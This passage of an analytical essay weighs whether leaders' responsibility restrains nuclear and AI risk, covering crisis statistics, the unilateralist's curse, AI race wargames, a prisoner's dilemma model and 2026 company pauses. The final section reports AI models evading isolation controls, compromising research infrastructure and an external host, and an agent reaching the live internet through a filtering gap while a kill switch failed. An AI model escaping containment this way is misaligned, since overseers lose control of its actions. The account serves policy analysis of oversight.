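These are upper limits. The true chance of nuclear use in a crisis could be far lower, but ten or twenty crises are too few to show that. Showing with the same confidence that restraint works at least 99 per cent of the time would take about 300 crises, all without nuclear use.

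Nobody knows how many crises to count as tests of nuclear restraint, but fewer of them must have tested a leader's sense of responsibility. A crisis tests responsibility only if neither fear of retaliation nor a lack of good targets would have stopped the leader anyway. If only three crises qualify, responsibility could fail 63 per cent of the time and there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of no nuclear use in all three.

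Earlier crises also affected later ones. The Cuban crisis frightened American and Soviet leaders into setting up the hotline, and every later leader knew how close that crisis had come to war. This learning probably lowered the risk, but it also means the later crises were not independent tests.

Counting years instead of crises gives a longer series but not much more information. The engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss in which heads means a major nuclear war, and counts 66 tails in a row. The chance of such a run would be 52 per cent if the risk were 1 per cent a year, and 94 per cent if it were 0.1 per cent. The run therefore favours the lower figure by less than two to one. Yet a child born now who lives for 85 years would have a 57 per cent chance of seeing a nuclear war at the higher risk and an 8 per cent chance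 at the lower one.

### How the risk adds up

If restraint is 99 per cent reliable in each crisis, as in the earlier example, it has a 61 per cent chance of lasting through fifty crises. At 98 per cent, the chance falls to 36 per cent. We cannot tell from the past which figure is right. Twenty crises in a row without nuclear use would be only slight evidence for the higher one, because the chance of such a run is 82 per cent at 99 per cent reliability and still 67 per cent at 98 per cent.

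A defender of the claim can object that the risk may be falling. Bundy thought that the tradition of non-use grew stronger with each decade, and if he was right, the outlook is much better. If the chance of nuclear use in a crisis starts at 2 per cent and falls by a tenth after each one, the chance of getting through fifty crises without nuclear use is 82 per cent, and further crises hardly reduce it.

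*Surviving the Unmanageable*, an article on nuclear crises in this century, credits empathy, restraint and clear communication with helping to keep Cold War crises from turning nuclear, but argues that these conditions cannot simply be carried over to the present. It notes that there are now more nuclear-armed rivals than in the Cold War, that their conventional and nuclear forces are more entangled, and that deep fakes can mislead leaders who must decide quickly.

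### When every actor has to hold back

The fifth condition is that every leader who has the means holds back. If five leaders face the same temptation and each independently holds back with probability 0.9, the probability that all five do so is 0.59. For ten leaders it is 0.35. To raise that to 0.9, each of the ten would need to hold back with a probability of about 0.99.

Good motives do not prevent harm when any member of a group can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each will do so if they estimate that it would do more good than harm. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. If the action is in fact harmful, one member who badly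 overestimates its value is enough to cause the harm. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, by analogy with the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overvalued the item.

If each member of a group of N has a chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one example, the harm is the same size as a typical error in the estimates, which makes p about 16 per cent. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50 per cent with four members and 82 per cent with ten.

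In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a uranium chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell nobody because he thought the discovery threatened mankind. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he came to believe he had overestimated the German threat. He seems to have felt responsible both when he kept the secret and when he shared it.

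The model fits publishing a discovery better than it fits ordering a nuclear strike. It assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it and that everyone pursues the common good, but leaders mostly put their own countries first. Nuclear-armed states also rarely face the same choice at the same moment.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the actors decide independently, which is often wrong. If all five have the same information and reason in the same way, they will hold back together or fail together. In the extreme case, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9 rather than 0.59, but a failure would involve all of them.

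Actors can also influence one another. If each fears that a rival will move first, the probability that any one of them holds back might fall from 0.9 to 0.8, and the probability that all five do would then be 0.33. An agreement they trusted might raise those probabilities to 0.98 and 0.90. Deterrence and the nuclear taboo both work through such influence, so treating the nine nuclear-armed states as independent risks probably overstates the danger in quiet times but could understate it in a crisis that draws in several of them.

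Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share what they know, accept a majority vote, or act only if the benefit looks well above zero. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

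When any one member of a group can block an action, the unilateralist's curse is reversed, and the group tends to act too rarely. This is useful if the main danger is acting wrongly, and it supports proposals to require a second official's consent for nuclear first use. If two officials would each wrongly approve a strike 10 per cent of the time, and judged independently, both would approve it only 1 per cent of the time. Officials who hear the same briefing are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

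Lone dissenters have sometimes been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone is usually beneficial. That may be true of leaks and inventions, but a country can recover from a mistaken leak much more easily than from a mistaken nuclear strike.

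### Looking back on a history we survived

People can only look back on a history they survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes us systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have left nobody to count them.

One example is a supervolcano with a 50 per cent chance of erupting in a given period and a 10 per cent chance that humanity survives if it does. Across 100 such planets, on average, 50 would have no eruption, 5 would have an eruption that people survive, and 45 would have one that kills everyone. People would remain on 55 planets, only 5 of which had an eruption, so the survivors would put the risk at about 9 per cent instead of 50 per cent. By the same reasoning, surviving historians might find eighty years without nuclear war no matter how dangerous those years had been.

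Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is itself evidence of low risk. If the volcano had a 50 per cent chance of erupting in each period, humanity would have only a 0.25 per cent chance of lasting ten periods. If the chance of an eruption was 9 per cent, humanity would have a 43 per cent chance of lasting that long. People who have survived ten periods should therefore strongly favour the lower estimate of the risk. Thomas argues that this cancels out the bias, so a long record is a fair guide to the true rate.

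He also imagines a Martian called Jill who studies the Earth's eruptions from a safe distance. She would still exist if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so she could have observed that outcome, and she can estimate the risk from the eruptions she sees. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts about the volcano and should reach the same estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point about Russian roulette. A player who survives has some reason to think he picked up the safer gun, even though he could not have observed his own death.

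Survival can be misleading evidence when someone has selected the survivors. A researcher who seeks out centenarians with a certain diet learns little about whether the diet is healthy, because he would probably have found some even if it weren't. If he had instead chosen young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet.

Thomas has the better argument, though he admits that it depends partly on contested views about how to reason from one's own existence. The dispute also matters less for nuclear weapons than for supervolcanoes, because a single nuclear strike would have left almost everyone alive to record it, and even a nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left some people to do so. More importantly, Thomas's conclusion requires a long series of observations, and we have only ten or twenty crises.

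### Luck or exaggeration

Near misses are an obvious source of more evidence because there have been so few crises, but experts disagree about what they mean. Gavin (2020) writes in *How Dangerous?* that "we don't really know why we have never had a thermonuclear war". Predictions of disaster have a poor record, since people considered a nuclear third world war all but inevitable as early as 1947. But declassified files show that Cold War crises were often more dangerous than people had thought.

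The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas led a European research project on incidents in which technical failures, breaches of protocol or other things beyond anyone's control prevented a catastrophe. According to CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, he concludes that the world has avoided unwanted nuclear explosions through deterrence but "also thanks to luck". The signals officer who got in Savitsky's way on B-59's ladder fits this idea of luck, because nobody had put him there to prevent a launch. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas also disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution, and warns that overconfidence in control is itself a danger.

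John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks the importance of nuclear weapons has been exaggerated. In *Atomic Obsession* (2009), he argues that they have had "at best a quite limited effect on history" and were essentially irrelevant to preventing a third world war. Writing in Foreign Affairs, Mueller (2018) adds that the United States spent $5–10 trillion on its arsenal during the Cold War, and that officials overestimated "the delicacy of the balance of terror". If he is right, there was little danger for luck to avert. In *Dismissing Doomsday*, a review of Mueller's book, DeGroot recalls a student with a similar but blunter view, who insisted that there had never been a nuclear crisis because no nation would be stupid enough to use the weapons.

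In *The Risks of Nuclear Weapons*, an exchange with Mueller, Horgan objects that this view relies too much on leaders being reasonable. He thinks the Cuban missile crisis shows how close rational men came to a very irrational decision.

Neither view gives much support to the claim that a leader's sense of responsibility can be relied on. If Pelopidas is right, responsible leaders were not enough to keep the world safe. On Mueller's view, leaders had little reason to use the weapons, so not using them took little sense of responsibility.

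One way to judge between Mueller and Pelopidas is to ask what else would have had to go wrong in each incident for a nuclear weapon to explode. Mueller's case is strongest where barriers other than chance remained. Petrov's superiors, for example, could have waited for radar to confirm the warning, and Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. The tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba support Pelopidas, whose case is strongest where only chance prevented an explosion, because Kennedy was preparing an invasion without knowing they were there.

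Newly opened archives would also help, especially from countries other than the United States. If each release made old crises look worse, the incidents still secret would probably be worse than we think. So far, the releases have made the danger in Cuba look greater but the confrontation at the blockade line much less serious. Pelopidas seems to be right about Cuba, while Mueller's view fits several of the false alarms better.

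### When a person stops a near miss

Hellman uses the supersonic airliner Concorde to explain why near misses matter. Before July 2000 no Concorde had had a fatal accident, so by that measure it was the safest airliner in the world. But its tyres had failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on slower jets, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. That July, a burst tyre ruptured a tank, the leaking fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Engineers could have seen the danger beforehand by studying how often tyres had failed and punctured tanks.

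Hellman applies the same method to nuclear weapons. He suggests a roughly 25 per cent chance that B-59 would have fired its torpedo, since one of the two officers involved reportedly wanted to. He also considers Kosovo in 1999, when a British general refused an American superior's order because he feared it would lead to fighting with Russian troops at Pristina airport. One of the two generals thought the risk worth taking, so Hellman's first guess is a 50 per cent chance that the British general would have agreed with the American.

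These figures are very rough. A disagreement between two people reveals little about what others in their place would do, and later evidence suggests that B-59 was further from firing than Hellman assumes. His overall estimate of the risk of a major nuclear war, on the order of 1 per cent a year, could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

His method is still useful for judging an incident that one person stopped. Such an incident counts as a failure for every safeguard that should have ended it earlier and as one success for the person. But a few successes prove little. Even if people had stopped all five of five such incidents, the chance of failure in the next one could still be as high as 45 per cent.

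It also matters whether someone else in the same job would have done the same. The officers who caught the false alarm of 1979 followed a procedure that the next shift could have followed, which is fairly good evidence of reliability. Petrov had to rely on his own judgement, so his success is much weaker evidence that another officer would have done the same.

The risk also depends on how often such incidents happen. Suppose that, on average, one incident every ten years reaches the last person who can stop it, and that this person fails one time in ten. The risk of disaster is then about 1 per cent a year, and the chance of getting through eighty years without a disaster is about 45 per cent.

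## Whether governments can be expected to show restraint over AI

Nuclear weapons will almost always stay unused if a president does nothing, but companies keep building more capable artificial intelligence models unless a government stops them. A leader who avoids deciding, as the Zurich volunteers tended to do when others depended on the result, would therefore let AI development continue.

### How AI differs from a nuclear launch

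Leaders must recognise a danger before they can feel responsible for preventing it. Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew that an all-out nuclear war would kill millions. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that AI has not yet caused mass deaths, and governments disagree about whether it could. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi says that it must develop under human control. Even a conscientious leader has no reason to show restraint if he expects no catastrophe. Leaders' views can change, however, and Axios' *First look* describes the Trump administration as having only just come round to the idea of AI safety.

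Companies also make most of the decisions about AI. They built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. A president can order a company to stop, but only after learning what it is doing and judging how dangerous it is. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium enriched to bomb grade, which a power station does not need. AI has no comparable line between peaceful and dangerous uses, because a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

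AI also becomes more capable gradually, through hundreds of training runs, purchases and product releases, each of which may look like a small addition to the last. The third condition, an identifiable moment of choice before the harm, may therefore never hold.

Slowing AI also means giving up growth, medical progress and perhaps military strength from the first day, whereas a country gives up almost nothing by leaving a missile in its silo in peacetime. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. A leader who feels answerable for the country's prosperity and defence may therefore think it is his duty to develop AI faster. This makes the fourth condition, that duty counts against the dangerous act, harder to meet with AI than in a nuclear crisis.

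Many governments and companies can build advanced AI, and restraint becomes less likely to hold as their number grows, as the arithmetic of independent actors showed. But only a few of them may matter most. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the computing power needed for advanced models. If both held back, they could slow most work on the best systems. They could do much less about models already released for public download, because users can copy them and cheaply remove their safeguards.

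### Decisions that do have a clear moment

Some AI decisions are as definite as a launch order. A defence minister approves a system that selects targets, or a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and cannot take them back. A president might also sign an order to halt training. Halts have specific dates, as OpenAI's temporary pauses in 2026 did. In such cases a named person can know beforehand that he will have to answer for the result.

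Of the decisions about AI, publishing an AI model's weights is most like a missile launch because nobody can reverse it, but a company executive usually makes that choice. Heads of government have more control over military uses, export licences and emergency orders. A sense of responsibility is most likely to restrain them in those decisions, which cover only part of the danger.

Klyman and Piliero add that governments can limit what they do with a technology even if they cannot stop it spreading. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, though both countries kept the ability to do so. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for how their warships behaved near each other, without limiting the ships themselves. These precedents are encouraging for narrow promises about use, but they are weaker evidence that a government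 would stop building something it wants.

### Forty-three games of an AI race

No government has yet had to decide whether to stop a rival's or its own most advanced AI in a crisis, so researchers have asked people to act out that choice. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, reviewed 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three of them had run between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. A turn works as follows:

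1. Each team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep either choice secret.
2. The facilitator works out the results of all the actions together, taking account of each team's budget and its soft, military and cyber power.
3. Successful research brings a team closer to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.
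4. When a team builds such a system, a roll of the dice usually decides whether it is safe.

In the games, companies almost always raced when all research was public. They stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally, and players commonly deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down. Cooperation usually came only when governments imposed it, by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Some games ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

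In the games, governments were mostly slow, still reacting to the last problem while companies created the next. Some that had acted firmly on safety early in a game later turned to other goals. When players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically, races often led to negotiations near the end, but these usually failed under time pressure. The best chances of a good outcome came from recognising the danger early, building trust over years and agreeing on treaties with strict verification, though even then a dice roll usually determined whether the AI was safe.

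At least 39 of the 43 games included players who worked on AI or were training to do so. Many of them already knew about the risks, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI is common. If such people race anyway, knowing about the danger is not enough to stop them, though a player told to run a technology company may race because he thinks real companies do. The games are therefore better evidence of what informed people expect governments and companies to do than of what real leaders would do.

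The study's method is another reason for caution. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results, and they had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases. They also say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Slow governments therefore fell behind partly because of the game's design, though the players could have chosen to act sooner.

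### Officials in RAND's exercises

The RAND Corporation has run a different kind of exercise, called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. By October 2025 the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, and the players had spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours in them, according to Girven, who works on the series. Ten to sixteen people usually play senior officials advising the president. They discuss a crisis for two hours and receive worse or unexpected news halfway through.

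*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game about a race with China to build AGI. Players learned that Beijing had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then an American company said it had already built AGI and asked for government support. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

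All of these players could have felt equally responsible and still chosen opposite policies, because they disagreed about the facts, as Castro and Khrushchev did in 1962 about whether Cuba could still be saved. The result resembles that of Schneider's nuclear wargame, in which teams that thought they could disable the enemy's weapons were more willing to strike. But Schneider and her colleagues assigned that advantage at random, while RAND's players brought their own beliefs. People who already favoured confronting China may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage.

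A second scenario gave players a reason to cooperate with China, if they could be sure of it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former American officials. In the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

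Before they knew this, players said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would require them to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming also made them favour more aggressive action. A conscientious president in that position might have threatened China over an attack it had not carried out.

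Players in every run wanted to shut down infected machines, which would have been a clear decision to hold technology back. But they doubted that the government could carry out a president's order to do so, because officials did not know which systems were vulnerable, private companies owned many of them, and some of the machines might have come from abroad.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts faced a more familiar danger, a pandemic that had begun with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. Several states and other groups were racing to get similar weapons. The players' advice depended on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it. They also had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress,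 and restrictions on AI models against action aimed at particular enemies. They most wanted better disease surveillance and early warning, which is sensible in a pandemic but does not require anyone to stop developing AI.

European officials struggled with a smaller crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with fifteen to twenty senior officials in each. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government funding. Restricting it meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product and harming a company it considered strategic. Officials also couldn't measure the danger independently, so they had to rely on the developer's assessment. They spent time debating whether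 they faced a national crisis. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

In RAND's exercises, a sense of responsibility could fail to produce restraint in several ways. A minister who feels answerable for jobs and past decisions may protect the company, and one who wants to restrain it may not know enough to act. The exercises show these problems in detail, but not how often they would occur. The players' choices had no real political, financial or personal consequences. They recommended policies without having to carry them out, and two hours is too short for lobbying, court cases or second thoughts. The designers also began each exercise with a crisis, so it could not test whether a government would show restraint before one. Girven says the series aims to improve preparedness and does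 not try to predict events.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Governments might also race without any failure of character or knowledge. Abraham and colleagues, who also work for RAND, show this with a simple mathematical model. In the model, one of two countries will reach AGI first. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster pace with less attention to risk, without knowing the other's choice.

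The first country to develop the technology receives a benefit A. The other can adopt it later and receives a smaller benefit B. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c from misuse, loss of control or war between great powers. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

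If we ignore the danger, accelerating raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), whatever its rival does. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table shows one country's expected payoff after subtracting the loss from the danger.

| Cost of the danger (c) | The country's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hold back | 60 | 26 |
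| 10 | Accelerate | 74 | 50 |
| 30 | Hold back | 60 | 6 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 54 | 30 |

When the loss from the danger is 10, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. Both therefore accelerate and end up with 50 each, when they would have had 60 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each gain by betraying the other but are worse off when both do so.

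Restraint can be rational when the harm from the danger is set at 30. A country that expects its rival to hold back gets a payoff of 60 by doing the same and only 54 by accelerating. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it should still accelerate too. Holding back becomes the better choice against a rival that holds back once the harm exceeds the gain from accelerating, which is 24 in this example.

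With the same payoffs, a country should hold back only if the chance of its rival doing the same exceeds the gain from accelerating divided by the harm from the danger. If the harm is 30, that chance must be above 80 per cent. If it is 100, 24 per cent is enough. Leaders who think that AI could be catastrophic therefore need much less confidence in each other to hold back than leaders who expect a moderate accident.

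A sense of responsibility could raise or lower the trust a leader needs in a rival before holding back. A leader who counts foreign deaths as well as those of his own citizens would give the danger more weight, which favours restraint. One who feels responsible for protecting his citizens from a dominant rival would put a higher value on coming first, which favours racing. If a leader is certain that the other side will race, the weight he gives the danger makes no difference, because in the model one country's recklessness causes all the harm. Abraham and colleagues admit that this assumption may be wrong. If a second racer made a catastrophe much more likely, holding back could make sense even when the rival raced.

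They also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, any of which could produce AGI. Until then, each country gains something from ordinary progress in AI, and those gains can reward restraint. Suppose the danger amounts to a loss of 10 and each country must choose one pace for the whole race. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, then for restraint to be worthwhile, a country must gain about 1.6 more per round from holding back together than from racing alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must gain 14 more. In this case, restraint is harder the closer AGI is, which is when people would most want it.

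Countries that can change their pace can also each promise to hold back for as long as the other does, and to race permanently if the other cheats. This works only if cheating can be detected, so Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification. American and Soviet leaders could count missile silos from the air, but a training run inside a data centre is much harder to see.

The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that governments direct their companies, that only two countries matter and that both have the same view of the benefits and dangers. Trump and Xi describe the dangers differently, and the size of the first-mover advantage is disputed. In a paper published in July 2026, RAND suggests that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it is better at managing risk and recovering from accidents. In the example above, if the second country's benefit rises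 from 20 to 50, the gain from accelerating falls from 24 to 15 and, at a danger cost of 30, the trust required falls from 80 to 50 per cent. Persuading leaders that second place is bearable may therefore help as much as persuading them that AI is dangerous.

### What governments agreed to in 2026

Trump and Xi held three summits in 2026 by the end of November, so they had chances to build some of this trust. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the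 other.

The two governments used different names for the subject. The White House said both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, set a limit on the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note that the leaders finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement.

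The channel could still be useful. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after they had nearly gone to war over Cuba, whereas this one would be in place before a comparable AI crisis. In a real version of the Robot Insurgency scenario, a quick and believable denial from Beijing might stop an American president from blaming China. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. But neither government has to slow or stop anything.

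In November the two leaders met again, in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. It is also unclear what counts as a major operation, and whether an officer who approves a machine's list of targets has been involved enough. The promise covers who makes decisions, as Biden and Xi's 2024 promise about nuclear weapons did, but does not limit how capable the AI systems may become.

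Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne reported that Bessent, who had announced the agreement, said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His argument follows the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma.

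The United States did adopt a binding rule that week, but it restrains China and doesn't require the American government to give up any of its own AI. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Companies that supply the chips or run the data centres must comply. The rule may slow Chinese development and give the United States more time to be careful, or it may convince Beijing that Washington is trying to win.

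France tried to bring in more countries. It signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with other governments and several AI companies, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call is a public declaration, not a law. A signer that ignored it could be embarrassed, but it does not commit the United States or China, the two governments that could do most to slow the race.

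The strictest measure is a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. If Congress passed it, companies would face a legal limit that did not depend on any president's conscience, though a president would still have to enforce it. Congress has not passed it, and it could not bind China.

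The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants both countries to slow down together, delaying superintelligence until 2040 through an international agreement that each side could verify. Companies would reveal almost everything about their work except the models' weights, so that outsiders could check it. This plan comes closer than any of the governments' agreements to resolving the prisoner's dilemma, because each side could see whether the other was holding back. But the plan's six authors have no power to carry it out. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, told Axios that it was worth recommending "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

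Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

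## How AI companies have acted when restraint was costly

Governments still leave most decisions about frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time) to the companies that build it. In 2026, three of those companies held something back even though they had a commercial reason to go ahead.

| When | Company | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | Anthropic | General access to Claude Mythos Preview |
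| August, for two weeks | OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models |
| Announced 9 October | Anthropic | Live internet access in internal evaluations |
| Before release on 23 October | Moonshot | Cyberattack material in a model's training data |

Unlike players in an exercise, who lose nothing by holding back, these companies gave up time, money or capability. But they were deciding how and when to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

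### Models held back and then released

In April Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because its hacking ability had increased sharply. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

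After reviewing the public evidence, the research group Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. So the danger was at least partly real, and Anthropic acted on what the model could do without waiting for an accident. Its decision is therefore the strongest example of company restraint in 2026. The cost is hard to estimate because Anthropic lost about two months of general sales, but a company also gets publicity from saying that its product is too powerful to sell.

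On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A defender of the delay can say it gave Anthropic time to build these safeguards, but it is doubtful that it also gave other organisations enough time to repair their software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent were therefore marked as fixed by November. The ledger may miss some repairs, but two months was too short for most of them.

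OpenAI took about five weeks over a similar decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company determined that its upcoming model Astra might have a "Critical" level of cyber capability, the top level in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that on 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September.

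An outside test confirmed the danger almost three months later. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The institute had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access, but the institute still thought the result supported the Critical rating. OpenAI had therefore recognised the danger correctly, which is the first of the five conditions, and released the model anyway because it trusted its safeguards.

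The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before releasing it by removing cyberattack material from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

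On 4 November Moonshot published the model's weights. Anyone can now test how well it hacks, so this act of restraint is easier to check than any other this year. But Moonshot cannot withdraw the model, and users can try to train the missing skills back in.

### OpenAI's two pauses

During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. After this, in August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

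OpenAI said that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for this. OpenAI also admitted that it had not previously monitored every training run in which models could use tools. These admissions are more believable because they are specific and rather embarrassing. But outsiders knew of the pause only because OpenAI announced it, and they had to take the company's word for what had stopped.

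The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an AI agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network's filtering, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot service, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* adds that the company's kill switch failed.

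OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further by attacking it. A condition like this is better than a fixed date because the company cannot just wait it out. However, OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the condition, and it took eleven days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment.

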